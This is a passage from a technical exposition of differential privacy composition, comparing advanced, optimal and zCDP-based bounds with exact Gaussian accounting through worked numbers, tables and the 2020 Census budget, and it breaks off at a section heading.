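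This result also limits composition theorems, because answering T questions with independent noise is a composition of T steps. If the total ε always grew more slowly than √T, an engineer could answer many questions with less noise than the lower bound requires. The logarithm is necessary too. *On Avoiding the Union Bound When Answering Multiple Differentially Private Queries* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2020) cites a proof that an error of order √(T ln(1/δ))/ε is the best possible for T questions of sensitivity 1.

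A bound can have the correct growth rate and still be numerically very loose. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, exactly calibrated Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 3.73√T times the sensitivity of one query. Steinke's lower bound, where it applies, requires an error of only about √T/27 on the same scale, roughly a hundred times less. Both figures grow as √T, but an engineer can't use the lower bound to determine whether a particular run has an ε of 5 or 50.

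Murtagh and Vadhan make the same distinction. They describe advanced composition as asymptotically correct but not exact, and stress that constant factors matter in practice. In the running example, some of the excess comes from the inequalities in the proof, and an exact calculation from the same pairs would remove it. The rest comes from the pairs themselves, and removing it requires more information about each step.

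## Optimal composition and what it is optimal for

Part of the excess in advanced composition comes from inequalities in its proof. Kairouz and colleagues eliminated that part with a theorem that gives the smallest total valid for every sequence of mechanisms with the stated (ε0, δ0) pairs. For the 100-step run, this optimal total is ε ≈ 28.6, compared with 33.4 from refined advanced composition and an exact value of 4.38. The inequalities therefore account for only about 5 of the 29 units of excess, and the other 24 come from describing each Gaussian step by a single (ε0, δ0) pair.

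### The worst-case mechanism

The theorem rests on one mechanism, which is the least private of all those that satisfy a given pair. Its input is a hidden bit, 0 for one dataset and 1 for the neighbour, and it works as follows:

- With probability δ0, it outputs the bit with the label "certain".
- Otherwise, it outputs a bit with the label "uncertain". This bit is correct with probability e^ε0/(1 + e^ε0) and wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^ε0).

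This is randomised response, except that it occasionally reveals the true bit with certainty. An output that does so could not have occurred under the other bit, so its privacy loss is infinite. Any other output has a loss of +ε0 if it is correct and −ε0 if it is wrong, and is e^ε0 times as likely to be correct as wrong.

Every other mechanism that satisfies the same pair can do no more harm, because its output is a processed version of this one. Someone who holds the worst-case output, but doesn't know the hidden bit, can turn it into an output with exactly the distribution of the other mechanism. Steinke builds the conversion from the split behind advanced composition, which separates the output distributions P and Q into main parts P′ and Q′, which differ by a factor of at most e^ε0 at any output, and remainders with weight δ0. Now define two new distributions:

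A = (e^ε0 · P′ − Q′) / (e^ε0 − 1)

B = (e^ε0 · Q′ − P′) / (e^ε0 − 1)

The limit on the factor keeps A and B nonnegative, and each has a total probability of 1. The converter draws from A when given an uncertain 0 and from B when given an uncertain 1. Given a certain bit, it draws from the remainder of P or Q, whichever the bit indicates. If the hidden bit is 0, the uncertain outputs result in draws from A and B with odds of e^ε0 to 1, and that mixture is exactly P′. If the hidden bit is 1, the odds reverse and the mixture is Q′.

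Kairouz and colleagues first proved the same fact geometrically. They plotted the false-positive and false-negative rates that an attacker can achieve against a mechanism, and observed that the worst-case mechanism allows every combination that the pair (ε0, δ0) permits. A 1953 theorem by David Blackwell then guarantees that a converter exists. Murtagh and Vadhan later constructed one explicitly using only elementary algebra.

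The argument extends to adaptive runs because the converter for step 50 may depend on the 49 earlier outputs. T independent copies of the worst-case mechanism are therefore enough to reproduce the whole run, and by post-processing, the run is at least as private as those copies. No smaller total can hold for every mechanism that satisfies the pair, because the worst-case mechanism is one of them.

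### The exact condition

This reduces the problem to counting. The probability that at least one of the T copies outputs a certain bit is 1 − (1 − δ0)^T, and the total loss is then infinite. Otherwise, if j of the losses are positive and T − j are negative, the total loss is (2j − T)ε0. The number j has a binomial distribution:

P(j) = C(T, j) · e^(jε0) / (1 + e^ε0)^T,

where C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of T. Putting these losses into the general formula for δ gives the theorem. All sequences of T mechanisms with the pair (ε0, δ0) satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

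δ ≥ 1 − (1 − δ0)^T + (1 − δ0)^T · Σⱼ P(j) · max(0, 1 − e^(ε − (2j − T)ε0)).

Three steps with ε0 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and δ0 = 0 make a small example. Each loss is positive with probability 2/3, so the possible totals are:

| Positive losses | Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.08 | 8/27 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 12/27 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 6/27 |
| 0 | −2.08 | 1/27 |

At ε = ln 2, only the first row has a loss above ε. That loss exceeds ε by 2 ln 2, so three quarters of the row's probability counts towards δ, and the smallest valid δ is 6/27, or about 0.22. If each step also had δ0 = 0.01, the probability of at least one failure in the run would be 0.03, and δ would rise to about 0.245.

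The calculation also works in reverse, to find the total ε for a given δ. For δ = 0.1, again with δ0 = 0, solving (8/27) · (1 − e^ε/8) = 0.1 gives e^ε = 5.3, or ε ≈ 1.67. Basic composition gives 2.08. The refined advanced formula gives 3.30, which is worse than basic composition because three steps are too few for the random parts to cancel much.

### Steps with different parameters

When all T steps have the same (ε, δ), the total loss has only T + 1 possible finite values, so a computer can easily evaluate the condition even for thousands of steps. If every step has a different ε, each of the 2^T patterns of positive and negative losses can produce a different total. For 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ patterns.

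Murtagh and Vadhan extended the exact condition to this case and proved that computing the optimal total exactly is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a problem such as Boolean satisfiability, so nobody is likely to find a fast method. Their proof shows that a fast method for computing optimal totals could also be used to count the ways to divide a set of integers into two groups with equal products, a problem already known to be #P-complete. The result holds even for very private steps, where every δ is zero and the ε values add up to less than any fixed constant.

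Approximating the optimal total is much easier than computing it exactly. Murtagh and Vadhan's algorithm rounds each ε up to a multiple of a small unit, so that many patterns share the same total, and adds up their probabilities using a table like those used for knapsack problems. Because it only rounds up, its answer is always a valid guarantee. For a chosen tolerance η, the answer exceeds the optimal total at e^(−η/2)·δ by at most η. The running time grows roughly as T³/η. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among many statistics from one dataset.

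The hardness result has little effect on model training, where long stretches of steps usually use the same noise level. In the two-phase run with 81 steps at one noise level and 16 at another, the total loss has at most 82 × 17 = 1,394 finite values, which a computer can list in full.

### How close the simpler bounds come

Kairouz and colleagues also derived a closed-form bound for engineers who want a formula. For steps with the same pair, it is

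ε = Tε0(e^ε0 − 1)/(e^ε0 + 1) + ε0√(2T · L),

where L is the smaller of ln(1/δ′) and ln(e + ε0√T/δ′). If Tε0 is smaller than this sum, the bound is Tε0 instead. The second logarithm is the smaller one only when ε0√T is below about 1, so it improves the bound only for very private runs.

Murtagh and Vadhan plotted this closed-form bound and the original advanced theorem against the optimal total, all with δ0 = 0. One set of curves fixes the total δ at 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸) and varies ε0, and another fixes ε0 at 0.005 and varies the total δ. As the number of steps grew, the closed-form bound settled at about 20% above the optimum and the original advanced theorem at 30–40% above it.

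In the running example, with ε0 = 0.461 and δ0 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the optimal total is 28.6. The closed-form bound gives 33.2, 16% higher, in line with the plots. The original advanced theorem gives 49.8, 74% higher. That theorem does worse here than in the plots because ε0 is much larger than 0.005, which inflates its mean term.

The plots compare theorems that all start from the same (ε, δ) pairs, so the percentages measure only the slack in the proofs. They don't measure how much an analyst overstates the privacy loss by reducing a Gaussian step to a pair, which in this run is a far larger effect. To certify ε = 4.38 for 100 steps, an engineer working from the pairs would need a noise multiplier of about 43 with the optimal theorem and 52 with the refined advanced theorem. The exact calculation requires 10.

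### Why the total is still 28.6

The worst-case step and the real Gaussian step satisfy the same pair but have very different privacy losses:

| | Worst-case step | Gaussian step, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per step | 0.104 | 0.005 |
| Variance of the loss per step | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Mean loss over 100 steps | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation over 100 steps | 4.5 | 1 |
| Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 28.6 | 4.38 |

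In both columns, the total ε is about four standard deviations above the mean. The optimal theorem therefore handles the tail of the sum well, and nearly all of the gap comes from the mean and variance it starts with.

Those values are so large because the worst-case mechanism's loss has a magnitude of at least 0.461 at every step. A Gaussian step's loss is typically around 0.1 and exceeds 0.461 only about once in 390,000 steps. The pair (0.461, 5 × 10⁻⁸) is one point on the step's privacy profile. It limits how much probability can lie beyond 0.461, but it is equally consistent with losses that cluster near zero and losses that are at the limit every time. A theorem that holds for every mechanism with this pair must cover the case where every loss is at the limit.

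Suppose an attacker has to guess which of the two candidate datasets, both equally likely, produced the outputs. A majority vote over the reported bits is right about 99% of the time after 100 worst-case steps, while the best possible guess after 100 Gaussian steps with σ = 10 is right about 69% of the time.

Choosing a different pair (ε0, δ0) does not solve the problem. The failure probabilities of the steps must together fit within the total δ, so δ0 can be at most about 10⁻⁷, and the exact profile of a step then requires ε0 to be at least 0.447. Dividing δ better between the steps and the tail of the sum lowers the optimal total only to about 28.5.

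### Where the theorem is tight, and where one more fact helps

The theorem is exact for randomised response, because that is the worst-case mechanism when δ0 = 0. Kairouz and colleagues show that it is also exact for counting queries with geometric noise (a whole-number version of Laplace noise) when one person's record changes every answer by 1, so that the loss is always +ε0 or −ε0.

Laplace noise comes close to the worst case for the optimal theorem, in which every loss is either +ε0 or −ε0. At a standard deviation of 10, where ε0 ≈ 0.141, about 93% of noise draws produce one of these two losses exactly. For 100 such releases, the theorem gives ε ≈ 6.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The true total is only slightly lower, because few draws produce a loss between the two values.

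Other mechanisms, such as the exponential mechanism, also have structure that the pair leaves out. The exponential mechanism privately selects option r from a list with probability proportional to e^(ε0·s(r)/2), where s(r) is a score that one person's record can change by at most 1. The loss for an option is ε0/2 times the change in its score, minus a constant that is the same for every option. For any two neighbouring datasets, all possible losses therefore lie in an interval of width ε0. The pair (ε0, 0) alone allows losses from −ε0 to +ε0, an interval twice as wide.

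Halving the interval reduces the largest possible mean loss from about ε0²/2 to ε0²/8, and halves the deviation term. For 100 selections with ε0 = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the optimal theorem gives ε ≈ 4.3, while Azuma's inequality applied to the narrower interval gives 2.5. So a fairly crude proof that uses one extra fact about the mechanism gives a smaller total than the best possible proof without it. Steinke writes that analysts usually know more about a mechanism than its two privacy parameters, for instance that it adds Gaussian noise, and describes this as the main reason for developing concentrated and Rényi differential privacy.

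### Is Gaussian noise special?

Kairouz and colleagues' remark that there is nothing special about Gaussian noise under composition rests on a pair of matching results. For T queries of sensitivity 1, they prove that noise with variance

8T · ln(e + ε/δ) / ε²

on each answer is enough for a total of (ε, δ). The result holds for Gaussian noise at any ε, and for Laplace noise when ε is at most 0.9. The remark is correct about growth rates. Both kinds of noise need a standard deviation that grows with √T, and neither pays for the tail twice if the analysis suits the noise.

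However, two mechanisms can satisfy the same sufficient condition without being equally private. For 100 queries with ε = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a standard deviation of 106 for either type of noise. Exact calculation shows that Gaussian noise needs only about 41, and Laplace noise about 58. Laplace noise therefore needs roughly twice the variance, but the formula does not show this difference because it is loose for both.

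The factor of two comes from the variance of the privacy loss. If both kinds of noise have standard deviation s, this variance is 1/s² for a Gaussian release and, for large s, close to 2/s² for a Laplace release. In the running example, where s = 10, the total ε is 4.38 with Gaussian noise and nearly 6.4 with Laplace noise. Steinke plots a similar comparison with ε0 = 0.1 per step and a total δ of 10⁻⁶. At 100 steps, the optimal theorem gives a total ε of about 4.8, and Gaussian noise with the same variance as the corresponding Laplace noise gives about 3.3.

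When Dwork and Rothblum introduced concentrated differential privacy, they accepted the mathematics of the optimal theorem but objected to its scope. Their own proof of a tighter bound on the mean loss uses a similar worst case, in which the loss is always −ε0, 0 or +ε0. They wrote that optimal bounds for arbitrary mechanisms are interesting, but that an analyst also wants bounds for the specific mechanisms being used. They also questioned the habit of setting a very low limit on the loss of each query to keep the total small, since a larger loss on one query may not matter if the sum stays small enough.

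For repeated Gaussian noise, their objection is the stronger argument. The 100-step run has no separate need for the limit of 0.461 on each step, and removing it lowers the certified total from 28.6 to 4.38 without changing the noise.

Gaussian noise also has a much larger advantage over Laplace noise in model training than in these comparisons of single numbers. Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of absolute changes rather than to the gradient's length, as Gaussian noise is. For a clipped gradient spread evenly over a million parameters, that sum is 1,000 times the length.

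## Zero-concentrated differential privacy and the cost of converting it

Zero-concentrated differential privacy describes a step with a single number, ρ. Unlike an (ε0, δ0) pair, ρ bounds the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Over repeated Gaussian steps, the ρ values add up exactly. The 100-step run has a total ρ of 0.5, and the analysis loses precision only when it converts this total into an (ε, δ) pair. The simplest conversion gives ε = 5.30 and a tighter one gives 4.73, compared with the exact value of 4.38.

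### Rényi divergence

The definition rests on Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how easy two probability distributions are to tell apart. Each measure in the family has an order α above 1. If P and Q are a mechanism's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and Z is the privacy loss, the divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E[e^((α−1)Z)]) / (α − 1).

The exponential gives large losses extra weight, which increases with the order α. The divergence approaches the mean loss as α approaches 1 and the largest possible loss as α grows without limit.

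Suppose a mechanism reports a hidden bit correctly three times out of four. Its privacy loss Z is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 with probability 3/4 and −1.10 with probability 1/4. For order 2, e^Z is either 3 or 1/3, so its average is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/3 and the divergence is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. For order 3, the average of e^(2Z) is 6.78, and the divergence is half its logarithm, 0.96. The divergences of all orders lie between the mean loss, 0.55, and the largest loss, 1.10.

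### From two parameters to one

Dwork and Rothblum introduced concentrated differential privacy, which limits the mean of the privacy loss with one parameter and its spread around that mean with another, τ. The tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, so the probability that the loss exceeds its mean by xτ is at most e^(−x²/2). Over several steps, the means add and so do the squares of τ.

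Bun and Steinke replaced the two limits with one. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ρα.

With t = α − 1, the same condition becomes E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every positive t. The right-hand side equals E[e^(tZ)] when Z is normal with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the definition compares every mechanism's loss with that of a Gaussian mechanism. It is called "zero-concentrated" because it limits the loss's distance above zero, whereas Dwork and Rothblum's definition limits the loss's distance from its own mean.

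The change also ensures that post-processing preserves a ρ-zCDP guarantee with the same ρ, because Rényi divergence never increases under post-processing. Bun and Steinke give an example in which post-processing weakens the older guarantee, although they show that the loss is at most a constant factor.

For the mechanism that reports a bit correctly three times out of four, the smallest valid ρ is 0.549, the mean loss. The definition's upper limit is then a straight line through the divergences at different orders, and the line fits worse as the order rises:

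| Order α | Divergence of the bit-reporting mechanism | Limit under ρ = 0.549 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 5.49 |

A Gaussian mechanism with the same ρ would match the right-hand column at every order. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes ρ as a scalar summary of the whole Rényi curve, one that is nearly tight for Gaussian mechanisms but can lose substantial information for other noise.

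Some mechanisms have no finite ρ. For example, publishing a person's raw record with even a tiny probability makes the divergence infinite at every order. Bun and Steinke cover such cases with an approximate version of zCDP that allows the guarantee to fail with probability δ. This version is unnecessary for Gaussian noise, which has a finite ρ.

### Gaussian steps add up exactly

The privacy loss of one Gaussian step is normal with mean m = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2m. For a normal quantity, the average of e^(tZ) is e raised to the power of t times the mean plus t²/2 times the variance, which here gives

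E[e^(tZ)] = e^(tm + t²m) = e^(t(t+1)m).

If we set t = α − 1, take the logarithm and divide by α − 1, we get D_α = αm. The step therefore has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and its divergence equals the upper bound ρα at every order. For σ = 10, ρ is 0.005.

The ρ parameters then add under composition. The total loss of two steps is Z₁ + Z₂, so e^(tZ) is the product of e^(tZ₁) and e^(tZ₂). For any output of the first step, the average of e^(tZ₂) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ₂). The average of the product is therefore at most e^(t(t+1)(ρ₁+ρ₂)), and the two steps together satisfy (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. This also holds for adaptive steps because the proof doesn't require the two losses to be independent.

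For the 100-step run, the values of ρ sum to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and the Rényi divergence of order α is exactly 0.5α. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, where μ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, so the two-phase run with μ = 1 also has ρ = 0.5.

Bun and Steinke prove that a ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for datasets that differ in k records, and that the Gaussian mechanism attains this bound. If two people's examples both reach the clipping bound in the same direction at every step, the run's ρ for the pair is 2, compared with 0.5 for one person.

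### The simple conversion

To turn ρ into an (ε, δ) pair, Bun and Steinke bound the probability that the total loss exceeds ε. They use Markov's inequality: a positive random quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Applied to e^((α−1)Z), the inequality gives

P[Z > ε] ≤ E[e^((α−1)Z)] / e^((α−1)ε) ≤ e^((α−1)(ρα − ε)).

This holds for every order above 1, so the analyst can pick the best one, α = (ε + ρ)/(2ρ). The bound becomes e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives

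ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is about 5.8 and ε is 0.5 + 4.80 = 5.30.

The refined advanced composition theorem is a special case of this formula. A step that satisfies pure differential privacy, with parameters (ε0, 0), has ρ of at most ε0²/2, so the total for T such steps is at most Tε0²/2, and converting that total gives exactly the refined theorem. Steinke proves the theorem this way. The fall from 33.4 to 5.30 in the running example therefore comes from using a smaller ρ for each step, not from a better way of summing the steps. An analyst who starts from the pair (0.461, 5 × 10⁻⁸) has to assume a ρ of 0.106, while one who knows that the noise is Gaussian can use 0.005.

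The simple conversion is still quite loose. For the 100-step run, the loss exceeds 5.30 with probability about 8 × 10⁻⁷, but Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵. The formula also counts the full probability of every loss above ε, instead of only the part that contributes to δ. Correcting for both effects gives a true δ at ε = 5.30 of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, less than a seventieth of the target.

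### The tighter conversion

Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, derived a better conversion by starting from the exact formula, δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))]. They look for the smallest constant c at which

max(0, 1 − e^(ε−z)) ≤ c · e^((α−1)z)

for every possible loss z. Averaging both sides then bounds δ by c times a quantity that ρ already limits. The simple conversion uses c = e^(−(α−1)ε), which makes the two sides of the inequality furthest from equal just above ε, where the right side is 1 and the left side is near 0. Calculus finds that the ratio of the two sides is tightest at z = ε − ln(1 − 1/α), a little above ε, and that the smallest valid constant is

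c = e^(−(α−1)ε) · (1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).

The two extra factors are the whole improvement. At the order that suits the running example, about 5.4, they multiply to 0.075, so the bound on δ falls to about a thirteenth of its former value at the same ε. Solving for ε gives

ε = ρα + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1),

and a computer minimises this over α. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Order α | Resulting ε |
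|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.753 |
| 5.3 | 4.730 |
| 5.44 | 4.728 |
| 5.5 | 4.729 |

Every row is a valid guarantee, and the smallest is 4.73. The curve is so flat near the minimum that a rough search over orders is enough. Bun and Steinke's 2016 paper includes a refinement of its simple rule that lies between the two and gives about 4.93.

An engineer who chooses the noise from a target can invert the simple rule by hand. The largest ρ that it certifies for a given (ε, δ) is

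ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))².

For ε = 4.38 this is 0.352, so 100 steps need a noise multiplier of √(100/(2 × 0.352)) ≈ 11.9. The tighter conversion gives the same ε with a multiplier of about 10.7, and the exact calculation gives it with 10. The tighter conversion therefore requires about 7% more noise than the exact calculation, whereas optimal composition from the steps' (ε, δ) pairs requires more than four times as much.

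### Why no conversion from ρ reaches 4.38

A conversion has to be valid for every mechanism with ρ = 0.5, and some of those mechanisms are less private at δ = 10⁻⁵ than Gaussian noise is. For example, suppose a mechanism almost always outputs nothing, but raises a flag with probability 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ on one dataset and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ on the neighbouring dataset. Its Rényi divergence stays below 0.5α at every order α, in both directions, so it satisfies 0.5-zCDP, although the divergence almost equals 0.5α near α = 5.4.

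For this mechanism, (ε, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy requires

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ ≤ e^ε × 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵,

so e^ε has to be at least 113 and ε at least 4.73. No correct conversion from ρ alone can give a smaller value, and to two decimal places the tighter conversion is already the best possible one here.

In the 100-step Gaussian run, an event with probability 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ under one dataset has probability at least 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ under the other. Putting these probabilities into the same inequality gives ε ≈ 4.38. The gap between 4.73 and 4.38 is therefore a difference between two real mechanisms. An analyst who knew that the divergence *equals* 0.5α at every order could recover the normal distribution of the loss and compute the exact total, but a zCDP guarantee gives only an upper limit on the divergence.

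Mechanisms with only two possible outputs, like the flag, are also the worst case in two more general results. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) gives the best conversion from a bound at one Rényi order, and *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives the best conversion from bounds at all orders.

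An (ε, δ) pair sometimes gives a tighter bound than ρ. For 100 releases with Laplace noise and ε0 ≈ 0.141 each, the rule ρ = ε0²/2 gives a total ρ of 1, which the tighter conversion turns into ε ≈ 7.1. Optimal composition of the pairs gives 6.4, because the pair (0.141, 0) limits each step's privacy loss to 0.141, and this limit is lost when only ρ is kept.

### From ρ to Gaussian differential privacy

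Someone who holds only a ρ value may want to report μ instead of (ε, δ). The reverse direction was already known: Dong and colleagues showed that μ-GDP implies (μ²/2)-zCDP, and also that the converse fails. A result from November 2026 settles how much larger μ has to be. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies μ-GDP with

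μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1 / (1 + e^(−t))), where t solves ρ = t · (e^t − 1)/(e^t + 1),

and that no smaller μ works for all of them.

The worst case is randomised response, which reports a hidden bit correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Its mean privacy loss, t(e^t − 1)/(e^t + 1), is also its smallest valid ρ, which explains the second equation. The first equation gives the pair of normal distributions that an attacker with equal error rates can tell apart as accurately as the two output distributions of randomised response.

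Chen and colleagues prove by contradiction that no ρ-zCDP mechanism is worse. If one broke the bound, some test on its output would beat the Gaussian trade-off curve. The test's yes-or-no answer is computed from that output by post-processing, so its Rényi divergences cannot exceed the mechanism's. But at a suitably chosen order α, the answer's divergence exceeds ρα, which contradicts the zCDP guarantee.

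For ρ = 0.5, t is about 1.04 and the converted μ is about 1.28, whereas the Gaussian run with this ρ has μ = 1. The corresponding randomised response reveals the correct bit 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best guess from the Gaussian run. In general, Chen and colleagues show that the converted μ lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ). The Gaussian mechanism has μ = √(2ρ), so converting through ρ increases μ by between 25% and 100%.

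The worst mechanism for a given ρ depends on how privacy is measured. Randomised response with t = 1.04 never has a loss above 1.04, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ it needs an ε of only about 1.04 and looks far more private than the Gaussian run. The flag mechanism hardly helps an attacker guess the dataset in general, but it is worse in the far tail. A μ derived from ρ alone has to cover both mechanisms. Converting ρ = 0.5 to μ = 1.28 and then reading off ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore gives about 5.86, which is looser than even the simple direct conversion. A run known to use Gaussian noise doesn't need this conversion, because μ = √(2ρ) is exact.

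### Convert once, at the end

Suppose an engineer divides the 100-step run into ten blocks of ten steps and reports an ε for each block. Each block has ρ = 0.05. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁵, each gets δ = 10⁻⁶, and the simple conversion gives

0.05 + 2√(0.05 × ln(10⁶)) ≈ 1.71.

Adding the ten values gives 17.1. Adding the ten ρ values first and converting their sum gives 5.30, from the same rule and for the same run. Better conversions do not remove the problem:

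| Conversion | Once, at the end | Ten blocks, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.30 | 17.1 |
| Tighter | 4.73 | 14.7 |
| Exact Gaussian profile | 4.38 | 13.7 |

Each conversion includes an allowance for an unusually large loss, and adding the converted values assumes that all ten blocks have such a loss in the same run. With n equal blocks, the simple rule gives a total of ρ + 2√(nρ ln(n/δ)), so the allowance grows slightly faster than √n. If every step is its own block, the total is about 57, higher than the 44.7 that basic composition gives from exact pairs. A team that trains a model in stages, or trains several models on the same data, should therefore record ρ for every stage and convert only the sum.

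For Gaussian differential privacy, by contrast, it is better to convert first. Chen and colleagues prove that converting each ρ to μ and then adding the squares of μ never gives a larger total than adding the ρ values and converting the sum. If the analyst knows only that each of 100 steps has ρ = 0.005, converting first gives μ ≈ 1.25 and converting last gives 1.28. Early conversion adds no separate allowance for the tail at each step, because μ still describes a whole curve. It also preserves the information that no single step contributed more than 0.005 to the total ρ.

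The US Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the 2020 census redistricting data, a figure that adds the results of two separate conversions. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced it through the Bureau's documents and code. The tables about persons have ρ ≈ 2.56 and those about housing units have ρ ≈ 0.07. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the tighter conversion gives ε = 17.14 and 2.47, which add up to 19.61. Converting the combined ρ of 2.63 once gives 17.44, which the Bureau's budget document also lists. The housing tables account for less than 3% of ρ but nearly 13% of the announced ε. Strictly, adding the two guarantees also doubles the stated δ.

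Even ε = 17.44 makes the protection look much weaker than it is. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a (17.44, 10⁻¹⁰) guarantee allows an attacker to detect a record almost every time. Terada and colleagues calculate that ρ = 2.63 alone limits detection to about 70%. Their estimate falls to about 49% when they treat the Bureau's integer-valued Gaussian noise as ordinary Gaussian noise.

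## How the gaps change with the noise, the number of steps and δ

The running example fixes the noise level, δ and the number of steps, and changing any of them changes the gaps between the methods. The table below keeps 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵ and varies the noise. Its values are direct calculations from each method's formula, not published figures. Optimal and advanced composition split δ evenly between the steps' own failures and the tail of the sum, as before. The advanced column uses the refined theorem in Steinke's combined form, so it uses simple addition wherever that gives a smaller ε.

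| μ | σ | Exact | Tighter zCDP | Simple zCDP | Optimal | Advanced | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.341 | 0.375 | 0.485 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 3.93 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.99 | 2.17 | 2.52 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.38 | 4.73 | 5.30 | 28.6 | 33.4 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 76.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 249 | 249 | 249 |

The exact and zCDP totals depend only on μ = √T/σ, so their values in the row for μ = 1 also apply to one step with σ = 1 or 10,000 steps with σ = 100. The three columns on the right are specific to 100 steps.

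Converting from zCDP overstates ε by a smaller percentage as the budget grows. The simple conversion overstates it by 42% at μ = 0.1 and 10% at μ = 5, and the tighter one by 10% and 6%. The methods that start from (ε0, δ0) pairs never come within a factor of four of the exact total. Advanced composition suits very private steps, such as those at σ = 100, where its total is little more than half that of simple addition. Even there, its total is about six times the exact one, and optimal composition's is about five times.

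### Why the zCDP gap narrows

The exact total and the two zCDP totals can all be written as

ε = μ²/2 + cμ,

where μ²/2 is the mean of the total privacy loss, μ is its standard deviation, and c is the number of standard deviations that the method allows above the mean. The methods differ only in c. For the simple conversion, c is √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 4.80, at every noise level. For the exact total, it rises from 3.36 at μ = 0.1 to 3.88 at μ = 1 and 4.12 at μ = 5. The tighter conversion stays between 0.34 and 0.40 above the exact value throughout.

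Dividing one total by the other gives the ratio

(c + μ/2) / (c_exact + μ/2).

When μ is small, the ratio is close to c/c_exact. For the simple conversion at μ = 0.1, this is 4.80/3.36 ≈ 1.43. When μ is large, the shared term μ/2 makes up more of both totals and the ratio moves towards 1. The absolute gap still widens as μ grows, from 0.14 to 3.4 for the simple conversion.

The exact c is smaller in very private runs because losses that exceed ε do so only slightly. At μ = 0.1, the total loss exceeds the exact ε of 0.341 with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is 39 times δ, but the typical excess is under 0.03, so only about 2.5% of that probability counts towards δ. At μ = 5, about half of the probability of exceeding ε counts. The simple conversion counts all of it, so it overstates ε by the largest proportion when the noise is heaviest. At μ = 0.01 it overstates ε by about 76%, although the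 exact ε is only 0.027 there, so the error hardly matters.

### Why the gap from pairs persists

For the pair-based methods, the useful quantity is k = ε0σ, the number of standard deviations of one step's loss that ε0 has to cover. At σ = 100 and δ0 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, k is about 4.1. Three approximations then explain the top row of the table:

- Basic composition gives Tε0 = √T · kμ. It uses a slightly larger δ0, which lowers k to 3.93, so the total is 39.3μ. The exact total is 3.41μ, and the ratio is about 11.5.
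- The deviation term of advanced composition is kμ√(2 ln(1/δ′)), or 4.08 × 4.94 × μ ≈ 20.2μ. This is 5.9 times the exact total, and the small mean term raises the ratio to 6.2.
- Optimal composition adds up 100 losses of +ε0 or −ε0. Their sum is roughly normal with standard deviation kμ, so the total is close to the exact total of a Gaussian run whose μ is k times as large. Here that μ is 0.41, for which the exact formula gives about 1.6.

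The third approximation also explains why the ratio for optimal composition increases down most of the table. Multiplying μ by k multiplies the deviation by k but the mean loss by k². In the running example, k is 4.6, and the exact formula at μ = 4.6 gives about 30, close to the true optimal total of 28.6. The ratio rises from 4.8 to 6.5.

In the last row, all three pair-based totals are equal. With σ = 2, each step has ε0 ≈ 2.5, and the worst-case mechanism produces a positive loss 92% of the time. The probability of 100 positive losses in a row is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. This is well above δ = 10⁻⁵, so even the best possible theorem gives the sum of the ε0 values, as the simplest one does.

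### Smaller δ

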